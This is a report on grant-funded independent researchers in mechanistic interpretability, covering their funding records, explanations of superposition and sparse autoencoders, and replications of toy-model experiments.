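# Grant-funded independent researchers in mechanistic interpretability

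## Who independent interpretability researchers are and what they study

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its outputs. AI companies and universities employ people to do this, and since about 2022 small philanthropic grants have also paid individuals who have no employer. One of them was Logan Riggs Smith, who received $40,000 every six months for two years from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes many of its grants to individuals, according to the fund's payout report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 Smith posted *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* on LessWrong, a public forum with many readers in AI safety.

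### Who counts as independent

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth, who has lived on LTFF grants while studying the theory of agency, distinguishes two senses of "independent". The narrow sense is self-employment. The broad sense is having no ready-made agenda, so that the researcher must decide alone which problems matter. Someone with a mentor can be self-employed and still lack independence in the broad sense. The narrow sense is more practical for classifying researchers because acknowledgements and grant lists show who paid for a piece of work but seldom who chose its topic. Here, an independent researcher is someone whose research is funded by a personal grant or stipend rather than by an employer, university or laboratory.

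Bylines are a poor guide to who is independent. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), which drew on Smith's experiments, lists Smith (as Logan Riggs), Hoagy Cunningham and Aidan Ewart under EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online volunteer collective. Readers could easily take them for its staff, but the acknowledgements credit the LTFF with supporting Smith and the foundation Open Philanthropy with supporting Robert Huben, who lists no affiliation. Cunningham had help from MATS, a mentored research programme, and, according to Zhang and colleagues, money from the LTFF. EleutherAI provided a place for discussion and computing time donated by the cloud company CoreWeave. Stipend holders count as independent even when their byline names a volunteer group, so Smith and Cunningham qualify, as does Huben.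 Lee Sharkey, whose affiliation is the safety organisation Apollo Research, does not. The paper names no funder for Ewart, whose status remains unclear.

MATS participants are a more borderline case. A fellow works with a mentor and needs that mentor's endorsement to stay on for six or twelve months after the main programme. During this extension, MATS arranges a monthly stipend, housing and compute, and holds the fellow accountable for progress. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* describes its payments, in the answer about tax, as private grants to individuals for independent research and a seminar programme. Fellows on an extension count as independent researchers here, though many are independent only in Wentworth's narrow sense.

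A doctoral student with a top-up grant does not count as an independent researcher, because the university supplies the supervisor and the position, and nobody can tell afterwards how much of the output to credit to the grant. The LTFF has made several such grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists one that freed a student from teaching and another towards a doctorate on the interpretability of neural networks. A researcher who works with a university can still count as independent. Can Rager's project page on Manifund, a platform where individuals award grants from a budget at their own discretion, describes a personal research stipend for work with a postdoc in David Bau's laboratory. Rager counts because the grant provides the income and the laboratory provides collaborators.

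Employees of startups don't count as independent researchers, even if a charitable fund helped start the company. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered a set of anomalous tokens, text fragments such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", while in the training programme MATS, then called SERI MATS. The LTFF later gave Rumbelow seed money for Leap Laboratories, but that grant funded an organisation. Santiago Aranguri, a mentor on the spring 2026 project list of SPAR, another training programme, is excluded both as a research scientist at the interpretability startup Goodfire and as a doctoral student on leave.

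Unpaid hobbyists are independent in the ordinary sense, but they do not count here either, because no grant pays for their work. They are excluded partly for convenience, since they leave no funding record. This also leaves out the early part of some careers. Wentworth, for example, was writing on LessWrong before leaving a job as a data scientist. Researchers who describe themselves as independent may or may not have a grant. SPAR lists both Yuxiao Li and Rohan Gupta as "Independent". Li counts because Longterm Wiki, a site that reproduces grant records, lists an LTFF stipend for Li, but the SPAR label does not show who, if anyone, pays Gupta.

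### Features, neurons and superposition

Much of the early grant-funded work starts from the problem that individual neurons are often hard to interpret. A layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, its activation, and each number is the output of one neuron. Networks would be easier to understand if every neuron stood for one property of the input. Some neurons in image-recognition networks do, such as those that respond to curves and little else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, observes that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, so a researcher learns little about what the network has picked up from inspecting one.

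Elhage and colleagues look for features in directions instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and on their account each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If feature *i* is present with strength xᵢ and has direction Wᵢ, it contributes xᵢWᵢ to the activation, and the contributions of all the features add up. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", as though gender were a direction. It is less clear what exactly should qualify as a feature, and Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions without committing to one.

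A space with 500 dimensions has room for at most 500 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may have use for many more features. Superposition is the hypothesis that the network stores them by giving them overlapping directions. This would explain polysemantic neurons, because each neuron would carry a share of many features. But overlapping features would also interfere with one another, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too.

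Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Give them unit vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2), W₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these vectors is cos 120°, or −0.5. The network stores an input by adding up the vectors of the active features, and reads a feature back by taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's own vector. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, removes the two false readings. In this example, two dimensions are therefore enough to represent three features without error. Elhage and colleagues write the whole procedure as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the bias b is zero in this example.

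When features 1 and 2 are active together, the network recovers each at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 1. Feature 3 has a value of −1, which the ReLU sets to 0. If all three features are active, their vectors cancel and the network recovers none of them.

The arrangement therefore helps only if features are sparse, meaning that they are seldom on at the same time. Suppose each feature is on with probability *p*, independently of the others. Without superposition, the network could keep two features at right angles and drop the third, for an expected squared error of *p*. The triangle has a squared error of 0.5 when exactly two features are on and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p² + 1.5p³. At p = 0.5, the triangle's expected error is about 0.56, worse than the 0.5 without superposition. At p = 0.01, it is 0.00015 rather than 0.01, smaller by a factor of about 66. Elhage and colleagues saw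 the same shift when they trained small networks on synthetic data. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept the two most important features at right angles when features were dense, and stored additional ones when features were sparse. They say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large learned list of directions, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will match one feature. In a simple example from Smith's post, the autoencoder rebuilds 2,048 neuron values for the last token of "Let u be f(8). Let w" mainly from two entries, one for the letter "w" and one for "Let" followed by a variable name. Sparse autoencoders later performed worse than simpler techniques at detecting known concepts and steering models, and Google DeepMind's interpretability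 team responded by giving them lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that they remain a strong tool for finding concepts that nobody had specified beforehand.

### The usual path

A typical path runs from self-study through a training programme to a stipend, then to forum posts and perhaps a preprint. Joseph Bloom, whose Manifund profile includes the words "independently funded", followed most of it. Bloom studied computational biology, spent two years as a data scientist at a proteomics startup, and then attended ARENA, a machine-learning bootcamp where a referee placed Bloom among the top three participants. The LTFF then granted Bloom a six-month stipend to work on decision transformers, models that learn to choose actions from recorded behaviour. Bloom later helped to maintain TransformerLens, a popular open-source package for interpretability, and released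 a set of sparse autoencoders through a LessWrong post. The stipend was something of a fallback. Thomas Larsen, who assessed the application, had encouraged Bloom to apply to safety organisations because he thought people generally get more done there than alone, but he considered an offer unlikely because the jobs were so competitive.

ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) teaches skills and does not fund research. Its ninth round, in October and November 2026, planned for about 30 people in London for four to five weeks. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. Participants spend one week on transformers and interpretability, when they build a transformer themselves and can work through a replication of a published result. They spend the last week on a small research project. ARENA also puts its exercises online for free and runs a Slack group for people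 studying them alone, so self-study covers much of the same material as the bootcamp.

The other large programmes pair newcomers with experienced researchers. SPAR offered 137 projects in spring 2026, each with one or more named mentors, on subjects ranging from sparse autoencoders to the screening of synthetic DNA. MATS is longer and better funded. Its winter 2027 round offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of compute and free housing over twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, and fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. MATS reports that about three quarters of fellows go on to the extension. The programme has grown a lot since June 2022, when the LTFF supported it and it lasted eight weeks and had seven mentors, including Wentworth.

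Participants in LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) spend thirteen weeks producing a research paper. They assess possible projects in the first week, then form teams of three or four, each with a supervisor. Each team writes a paper and submits it as a preprint or to a workshop or conference. Participants receive £15,000 for living costs. By the payment test, they are independent researchers for those weeks, but working in a supervised team to a deadline is far from independent in Wentworth's broader sense.

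According to a rough model that Wentworth attributes to Oliver Habryka, an LTFF fund manager, people who win a first grant outside these programmes usually have an application that shows they understand the problem well, a reference from someone the managers trust, or online writing that shows the same understanding. Wentworth expects most newcomers to rely on the writing, so a LessWrong post can serve as both a publication and a credential. Once the posts exist, the application takes about a day.

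### Why outsiders could take part

Interpretability research requires access to a model's weights and activations, which small open models provide but chat windows do not. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, freely downloadable models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training one of their autoencoders took less than an hour on a single A40, a data-centre graphics processor. Toy models need even less computing, and Elhage and colleagues published a notebook that readers can use to reproduce several of their figures. A whole study takes more resources than a single run. Besides the donated computing time, Cunningham and colleagues had free credits from OpenAI, whose models wrote and scored the descriptions of their features. Small models also limit what researchers can find, and Smith's list of next steps includes dictionaries for "much, much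 larger models".

The forums mattered as much as the hardware, because they accept work that no journal would take. Smith's post includes a section headed "Failures". In it, Smith reports spending about two minutes on each of the 70 features that looked most reliable, and invites others to continue or replicate the work. Another LessWrong post, *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, links to some slides and describes the update as "very small and scrappy". Other researchers can see such work months before a finished paper could reach them, but they have to do much of the checking themselves.

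Some of this work later becomes a preprint on arXiv, a server that hosts papers without peer review, but writing a paper from forum posts takes extra effort. Zhang and colleagues describe a grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid for turning LessWrong posts into academic papers with the help of outside writers. The posts were about steering language models by adding vectors to their activations. The grant led to two preprints. As far as the fund knew in 2024, neither had appeared in a journal or at a conference. Criticism on the forums is quick but far from guaranteed. Wentworth warns that experienced researchers ignore most posts they do not find promising, and advises newcomers who want feedback to write to people and ask for it.

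## Grant records: who was paid, how much and by whom

The LTFF left the most detailed public record of grants to individual interpretability researchers. From May 2023 to March 2024, it decided on 825 applications and accepted 159 (19.3%), according to Zhang and colleagues. The acceptance rate was 23.7% excluding applications it rejected before a full assessment. Over the same period, it paid out 141 grants worth $5.36 million. The fund closed in August 2026 and had published no later report of this kind by November, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). These older figures cover the months when grant-funded researchers published their first results on sparse autoencoders.

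### How a grant to an individual works

Applicants tell the fund what the work is, how long it will take and how much it will cost. One fund manager then leads the assessment. In 2023, for example, Arthur Conmy applied for six months of funding to work with Neel Nanda, a mentor to many newcomers. Conmy was studying attention heads that push a language model away from the right answer in a well-known test task. The managers approved $52,000. According to *Arthur Conmy*, a page from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a sister fund with the same managers, Conmy's earlier research had impressed them, especially the contribution to *Interpretability in the Wild*, and Nanda had a good record with junior researchers.

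When managers disagree, they vote. Zhang and colleagues describe how a $99,330 grant for AI safety websites passed with one manager's strong support, although two others doubted that it met the fund's standard. The fund leans towards approving a grant when one manager is very keen and the rest are neutral, because it expects much of its impact to come from a few big successes and thinks that individual excitement is a better guide to these than consensus. This probably helps applicants with unusual plans, who need to convince only one manager.

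Managers commonly aim to set stipends at about 70% of what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the same place. They may change requests far from this figure, and they cut high requests more readily than they raise low ones. The grant comes without health insurance, an office or administrative support, so recipients spend part of it on things an employer would normally provide.

Most stipends last a few months, usually six. Some grantees also receive money for computing. Yuxiao Li's $45,000 grant consisted of a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for compute, and Joshua Clymer, who was building a benchmark, received $1,500 only to rent graphics processors. Grantees send progress reports, but Zhang and colleagues describe outcomes for only a handful of grants they chose to highlight. For the rest, the public record contains only the recipient's name, the amount, the month and a sentence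 or two about the grant's purpose.

### The LTFF's interpretability grants

The fund did not label its grants by subject, so this count covers every entry in the report's appendix that names an individual and mentions interpretability, sparse coding or sparse autoencoders in its purpose. It excludes organisations and training courses. By this count, the fund recommended 21 grants to 19 people, worth $843,147 in total. The grants range from $5,004 to $75,000, with a median of $40,000. Together they make up about 13% of the $6.29 million that the fund recommended in the period. Three of the 21 are dated April 2024, a month after the period ends.

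| Grantee | Amount | Award date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa | $75,000 | December 2023 | Six months on interpretability and control |
| Bryce Meyer | $50,000 | August 2023 | Open-source interpretability software |
| Logan Smith | $40,000 | October 2023 | Further work on sparse autoencoders |
| Hoagy Cunningham | $35,923 | October 2023 | A paper on sparse coding, and later research |
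| Sviatoslav Chalnev | $35,000 | July 2023 | Six months on interpretability and open-source tools |
| Aidan Ewart | $7,929 | October 2023 | Six months, part-time, on language models |
| Cindy Wu | $5,004 | August 2023 | Four months extending a master's thesis |

Kwa received more than nine times as much as Ewart, though both had six-month grants. Ewart worked part-time, and the 70% rule makes pay depend on location and experience, so the amounts are a poor measure of how highly the fund rated each person. At the median, a full-time researcher on a six-month stipend would earn the equivalent of $80,000 a year before tax.

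The rule misses four relevant grants. Oscar Balcells received $40,356 to study the mechanisms behind chat models' refusals, and Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski received $27,892 for "internal concept extraction". The other two grants reached individuals through organisations. AI Safety Support Ltd. received $50,000 so that Jay Bailey could work on Joseph Bloom's decision transformer project, and the research non-profit FAR.AI administered $40,000 for Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn their forum posts into papers. Adding these four grants brings the total to about $1 million. The rule also includes Matthias Dellago, whose $25,907 grant supported a master's thesis and who may have been closer to a student than to an independent researcher.

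The entries for 11 of the 21 grants list a mentor, a training programme, a university or a host group. Bilal Chughtai had one grant for a project under Nanda's supervision and another for work with David Bau, and Zachary Furman was part of Daniel Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne. The other ten entries, including those for Smith, Chalnev, Kwa and Li, list no such support, though Smith had several co-authors. Three of the 21 grants paid partly for study.

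The award dates may also not show when the funded work was done. Cunningham, Ewart and Smith posted their paper on sparse autoencoders in September 2023, but all three have grants dated October 2023, and Cunningham's was partly for drafting a paper. The fund may have completed the paperwork late, or it may have paid for work already done, as it openly did for two researchers that month. Smith's grant was for "further pursuing" the idea, so it cannot have paid for the first results. Ewart's grant shows that Ewart was an independent researcher from that autumn, but not who, if anyone, paid for the earlier work.

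Earlier LTFF grants supported Smith and Cunningham for other work, so the fund in effect paid for their time, and they changed topic. Zhang and colleagues credit the fund's two years of support for Smith with the sparse autoencoder results, but the grant's listed purpose is building language-model tools to help alignment researchers. Cunningham received $20,000 in October 2022 to study how to stop models hiding information in representations that look interpretable. Searching the fund's records for the project's subject would therefore not have found it.

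### Open Philanthropy and the regrantors

Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of AI safety, recommended $70,000 for Nanda's independent research on interpretability, an amount close to the top of the LTFF's range. Its three-sentence public entry lists no end date or deliverable. Nanda now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and gives grants through Manifund.

On Manifund, one person can approve a grant without a committee. A donor gives money to the platform's charity and divides it among regrantors, people whose judgement the donor trusts. A regrantor chooses a project, often after talking to the applicant, and publicly explains the choice. Manifund's staff check that the grant is genuine, legal and within the charity's mission, and the recipient then withdraws the money. Researchers can also post proposals, which regrantors or ordinary donors may fund.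 When Manifund launched the programme in 2023, it gave 14 regrantors between $50,000 and $400,000 each and expected a typical grant to take less than two weeks after the first conversation.

Regrants could extend a stipend from another funder. In February 2023, the LTFF gave Bloom $50,000 for six months. According to Manifund, a $25,000 regrant that July enabled six months of Bloom's research.

By early November 2026, Nanda had made 44 donations totalling $587,394 from his own account on the platform and had $69,225 left to give, according to Manifund's *Neel Nanda*. Only ten have titles that mention interpretability, sparse autoencoders or the field's two main software packages, SAELens and TransformerLens. They total $124,200, about a fifth of the money donated. The largest of these was $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on improving sparse autoencoders. Two others,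 of $11,000 each, paid for work on sparse autoencoder features and for a month on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In mid-2026 Nanda gave $15,000 and $5,400 to projects described simply as interpretability research. By contrast, he gave $200,000 in a single donation to Forethought, an organisation that studies how society should prepare for superintelligent AI.

The other regrantors gave the field even less. Thirteen of them distributed $2 million in the 2025 programme, according to Manifund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026, and only seven have titles that mention interpretability or its software. Those seven total about $35,000, most of it for maintaining TransformerLens and SAELens. Some of the other grants may also have funded interpretability work without mentioning it in their titles.

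### The shortage of 2023 and the higher bar

The LTFF began to run short of money as applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to about 90 a month in early 2023. It had raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022, when funding for this kind of work fell. Under the new standard, it would have rejected 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In July 2023 it had slightly less than $1 million in reserve, roughly what it had been spending each month that spring.

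In response, the fund put on hold about 40% of the grants that had cleared the new bar, starting with the weakest. Some applicants did not know about the hold. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had applied at the end of April and emailed twice in four months without an answer, and a fund manager apologised for missing the emails. Zhang and colleagues write that the bar kept rising and peaked around September. Open Philanthropy had offered to add two dollars for every dollar from other donors, and once the fund had used up that offer, it could return to roughly its early 2023 bar.

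Such delays are harder on an individual than on an organisation with savings. EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, acknowledges that applicants who are not funded in time may have to start a doctorate or take a secure job instead. The records do not show how many interpretability researchers did so. Six of the 21 grants in the tally date from October 2023, the month after the peak, so the shortage did not stop the fund from supporting the field.

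In the same report the LTFF announced a second, narrower change, which was to judge mechanistic interpretability grants more strictly because other funders and employers had become interested in the field. It partly credited its own grantees for that interest, and it hoped to encourage work on other approaches to AI safety. Zhang and colleagues call the change mild to moderate and say the managers still felt broadly optimistic about interpretability.

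It is hard to say how much the stricter standard for interpretability proposals mattered, because by 2025 the whole fund was also giving away much less money. It had made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024. According to Manifund, the fund's public database lists only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million, and 13 in 2026.

### Where an individual could apply in late 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) no longer takes applications. Its managers wanted to work on other projects, and Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, also mentions legal friction. According to the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, grants to individuals were among the kinds that took disproportionate effort and created risk for the charity behind the fund. The fund had about $3.7 million left. The managers set aside around $2.8 million for existing applicants and longtermist projects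 and gave the other $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

The successor fund is a realistic option, though outsiders can't yet judge an applicant's chances. It accepts applications from individuals at any time, covers technical AI safety and usually gives less than $150,000. But EA Funds believes new organisations are scarcer than new researchers, and wants the fund to help start more organisations. By 1 November the fund had not published any of its grants, and it warned applicants on its application form that replies would be slow.

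Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is now unlikely to fund a lone researcher. It plans to give $1 billion to work on catastrophic risks in 2026, but it finds most of its grants through its own research. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving handed its career-change programme to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, in September. Coefficient Giving's call for new AI safety organisations is for founders, with funding starting at $200,000.

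BlueDot is probably the best place for a newcomer to apply first. Its Career Transition Grants pay people to move into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. They generally start at $20,000 and can reach $200,000. The application takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot decides in about 12 days. By November 2026 it had made 95 of these grants, averaging about $59,500. Its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000 but average about $3,000, which is enough for computing or travel but too little to live on for long. BlueDot's totals do not include how many recipients study interpretability or how many applicants it turned down.

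Established independents have more to gain from Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026. Applicants answer three questions, on the work, the money and the people involved, and add some practical details. Evaluators then rank the projects, and funders choose which evaluators to follow. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Individuals are eligible. The platform's organisers expected to distribute about $45 million in the first round, but they had not published the results by 1 November, so the share going to individuals was unknown. The GTR AI Safety Fund, based in Berlin, also accepts individuals. It asks for a proposal of one to three pages and aims to respond within 21 days.

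Small grants are quicker to get but can be highly competitive. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, fewer than 6%. According to Manifund's *Find funding fast*, the researcher Leo Gao had made ten $10,000 grants by mid-2026, mainly for technical safety work. An independent researcher with a public record might win one of these $10,000 grants, which would cover only about six weeks at the LTFF's median rate.

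The largest recent call devoted to interpretability came from Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in AI models. The listing *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, an AI-generated summary, includes individual researchers among eligible applicants. This probably means little in practice, because the smallest award is four times the largest grant in the LTFF tally and Schmidt Sciences mostly funds academic research. An independent researcher would have a much better chance on a university team. The call closed in May 2026, and Schmidt Sciences had named no winners by November.

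The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, is only slightly more promising. Its awards typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and the lower figure could support one person for a year. But UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and funded 60. That is an acceptance rate of at most 7.5%, well below the LTFF's 19.3%. The three projects UK AISI describes come from LawZero (a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio), economists at Yale and MIT, and researchers at Stanford. OpenAI uses "independent" to mean outside the leading AI companies, which includes professors with their own laboratories.

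The rules of other programmes exclude lone applicants. Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data, has a $5 million safety fund that covers interpretability but pays only institutions. FAR.AI says it supports independent researchers, but it considers only people nominated by established experts, and the four recipients on its *Grantmaking* page all work at universities.

### What grant records leave out

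Some grants are missing or have no name attached. In the eleven months covered by the LTFF's report, 25 grantees asked for anonymity and another 13, who received $529,819 in total, asked the fund to publish nothing. Five of the anonymous grants were clearly for interpretability, and they add $442,065 to the tally. More than half of that is one $275,000 grant for a research platform, including money for contractors. The report also omits Conmy's $52,000 grant, although it is dated July 2023. According to Manifund, the fund's public database lacks about 123 grants worth $4.9 million from the fund's whole history.

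Even a published sum may differ from what a researcher received. Zhang and colleagues give a total of $790,251 for the anonymous grants, but the entries in their report add up to about $1.01 million, perhaps because the fund had not yet paid all of them. One person's income can also come from several sources, as Bloom's did, and no register combines them or shows unpaid months between grants.

The lack of information about rejected applicants is a more serious gap. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) turned down 666 applications in the period and publishes near misses only in fictionalised form, which it says is to keep applicants from being identified. Without their names, nobody outside the fund can check whether grantees went on to do more or better interpretability research than similar people who were rejected. Some grantees might have done the same work on savings, at a university or in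 a job. The published records also don't show which applicants gave up after a rejection.

Finally, each grant's stated purpose is a plan, which the applicant usually wrote when applying and the fund sometimes adjusted later. Nathaniel Monson's $70,000 grant, for example, had the goal of solving one of Nanda's 200 open problems in the field, but the entry does not record whether Monson solved it. The report gives few outcomes, all for the highlighted grants, which Zhang and colleagues warn are unlikely to be typical. Finding out what the money produced requires looking up the recipients' forum posts, papers and code.

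## Toy-model experiments on superposition

Independent researchers had a small part in the first experiments on superposition. These experiments used toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data with known features. Companies ran the two central experiments. In September 2022, Anthropic showed that toy models store features in superposition, and in December, Conjecture, an AI safety company, showed that a sparse autoencoder can recover such features. Adam Jermyn, who had a personal grant, looked for ways to train toy models whose neurons each respond to one feature. In June 2023, other grant-funded researchers reproduced Conjecture's experiment and released their code.

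### Outside replications of Anthropic's paper

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard discussed early results with outside researchers and invited them to comment. The comments appear below the paper and include six replications. The replicators wrote their own code from the description in an early draft.

| Replicator | Position at the time | What they reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan | Research intern, Redwood Research | Basic results, phase changes and one plot of feature geometry |
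| Tom McGrath | Research scientist, DeepMind | Basic results and phase changes |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing | Alignment team, OpenAI | Basic results, geometry and learning dynamics |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn | Senior research scholar, Future of Humanity Institute, and SERI MATS scholar | Some of the main plots, in very small models |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Doctoral student, University of Tübingen, with a personal stipend | Basic results and the section on individual neurons |
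| Adam Jermyn | Independent, working with Nicholas Schiefer of Anthropic and Evan Hubinger of MIRI, a research institute | Several results, as a basis for new experiments |

All six reported results that agreed with Anthropic's, so a bug in the company's code is unlikely to explain its findings. The agreement is much weaker evidence about real networks, because everyone trained the same kind of artificial model.

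Two of the replicators, both working at organisations, also found something new. Sachan found that the conditions for superposition depend heavily on the activation function, the non-linear step in the network. McGrath worked out the exact loss for two features in one dimension. When both features are important and often active, the best solution can be to give them nearly the same direction, so that the network confuses them. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realised this could happen without correlated features.

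Hobbhahn is a borderline case. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn* records a $30,103 stipend from the LTFF's managers, from July 2022, for nine months of AI safety research alongside a doctorate. The grant paid for work outside the degree, but this report does not count doctoral students as independent. Jermyn is therefore the only clearly independent researcher among the replicators.

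### Jermyn's monosemantic toy models

Jermyn was an astrophysicist at the Flatiron Institute before turning to AI safety, and his website dates his fellowship there from 2019 to 2022. His two co-authors had employers, but Elhage and colleagues call Jermyn an independent researcher. Open Philanthropy lists a grant of $19,231 under the title *Adam Jermyn independent AI alignment research*. The entry has no date, so the grant may have begun after some of the work.

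In November 2022, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, asked whether a change in training could produce monosemantic neurons, which respond to one feature each. In their main task, an input had 512 possible features, of which eight were active on average. A fixed random matrix P compressed the feature strengths *f* into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover all 512 strengths from them:

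x = Pf, y = L₂ ReLU(L₁x + b)

L₁ and L₂ are learned matrices, b is a learned bias, and the loss is ‖f − y‖². Unlike Anthropic's toy model, this one has a separate hidden layer, which let Jermyn and colleagues vary the number of neurons (usually 1,024) without changing the features or the input.

To score a neuron, they switched on each feature alone at strength 1, then divided the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all the features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and they called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

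Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. The neurons for the other four fell slightly short of the threshold for monosemanticity. At low rates, many neurons were polysemantic. In this task, then, the number of polysemantic neurons depended partly on which solution training happened to find.

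The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron silent until its input is large enough and so filter out weak interference from other features. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. No neuron could fire, so the network could not learn. To fix this, they added a slight decay that moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to respond, and turned it off for the second half of training. Networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with a loss comparable to before. The more usual method, a penalty on neuron activity, gave similar results at its best setting.

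The method had clear limits:

- Each network kept a group of highly polysemantic neurons, about as many as there were input dimensions. With 64 dimensions there were 65.
- Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons but cost more computing. Jermyn and colleagues tried to save computing by removing connections, which made the loss much worse.
- When the average number of active features reached about twice the number of input dimensions, almost no monosemantic neurons remained.
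- In a harder task, which required absolute values, the negative starting bias was not enough without a slower decay or a higher learning rate.

They also could not work out how their most polysemantic networks solved the task. The paper has no experiments on language models, where nobody can count the features in advance or choose how often they occur.

Jermyn was still independent in January 2023, when he commented on a second Anthropic paper, *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes toy models trained on limited data. A model stored each training example in its own direction when there were few examples, and a handful of general features when there were many. Its performance on new data got worse in between.

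Jermyn found the same three stages, but general features appeared at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000, and the test loss in the middle stage reached 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the paper. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the discrepancy. They suspected a difference in training settings and were not very concerned, because their argument depended only on the transition existing.

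Jermyn also tested two explanations for the point at which general features appear. One was that weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, eventually stops the network from storing every example. The other was that the network needs to see each feature several times in different combinations. Changing the weight decay did not move that point, but changing the frequency of the features did. Models with two hidden dimensions learned general features after seeing each feature about ten times. The pattern was less clear in models with more dimensions.

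### Conjecture's sparse autoencoder

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge left the network unchanged and tried to separate its features afterwards. All three worked at Conjecture in December 2022, so they were not independent. They published early so that others could start using the method, and Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes the results as preliminary and incomplete.

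They first made artificial activations, using 512 random unit vectors in 256 dimensions as the true features and making some features more likely to be active than others. Each data point was a sum of about five of these vectors, with strengths between 0 and 1. They then trained an autoencoder on the sums alone.

For an activation x, the autoencoder computes a list of coefficients c and uses them to rebuild x:

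c = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ), x̂ = Dc

Each column of D is one dictionary entry, and its coefficient is the amount of that entry in the reconstruction. Conjecture fixed the length of every column at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink all its coefficients and lengthen the columns to compensate. Training minimises

L = (1/h)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J) Σⱼ|cⱼ|

where h is the number of dimensions, J is the number of dictionary entries and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which charges for the total size of the coefficients.

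The three vectors at 120 degrees from the earlier example show why the penalty is necessary. Suppose they are already the dictionary and the input is W₁. The three vectors sum to zero, so adding the same amount *t* of each changes nothing:

(1 + t)W₁ + tW₂ + tW₃ = W₁

The coefficients (1 + t, t, t) therefore reconstruct W₁ perfectly for every *t* ≥ 0 (the ReLU rules out negative coefficients), so reconstruction error alone can't distinguish among them. Their L1 penalty is 1 + 3t, which is lowest at t = 0, where only the first entry is active.

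The L1 penalty also tends to make an autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present, even when it has found the right direction. A reader of the report illustrated this with one coefficient, c. If the right value is 2 and the loss is (c − 2)² + c, the loss is lowest at c = 1.5.

In the triangle example the dictionary is known, but Conjecture's autoencoder had to learn it. The team had thought it might rebuild the data well from the wrong directions, and other researchers they asked were unsure too. To find out, they used mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each true feature F_g, MMCS takes the most similar dictionary entry, and then averages over all G features:

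MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g maxⱼ cos(Dⱼ, F_g)

The maximum is needed because the autoencoder can learn the features in any order. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.2. Surplus entries don't lower the score, so a dictionary with several copies of each feature could also score 1.

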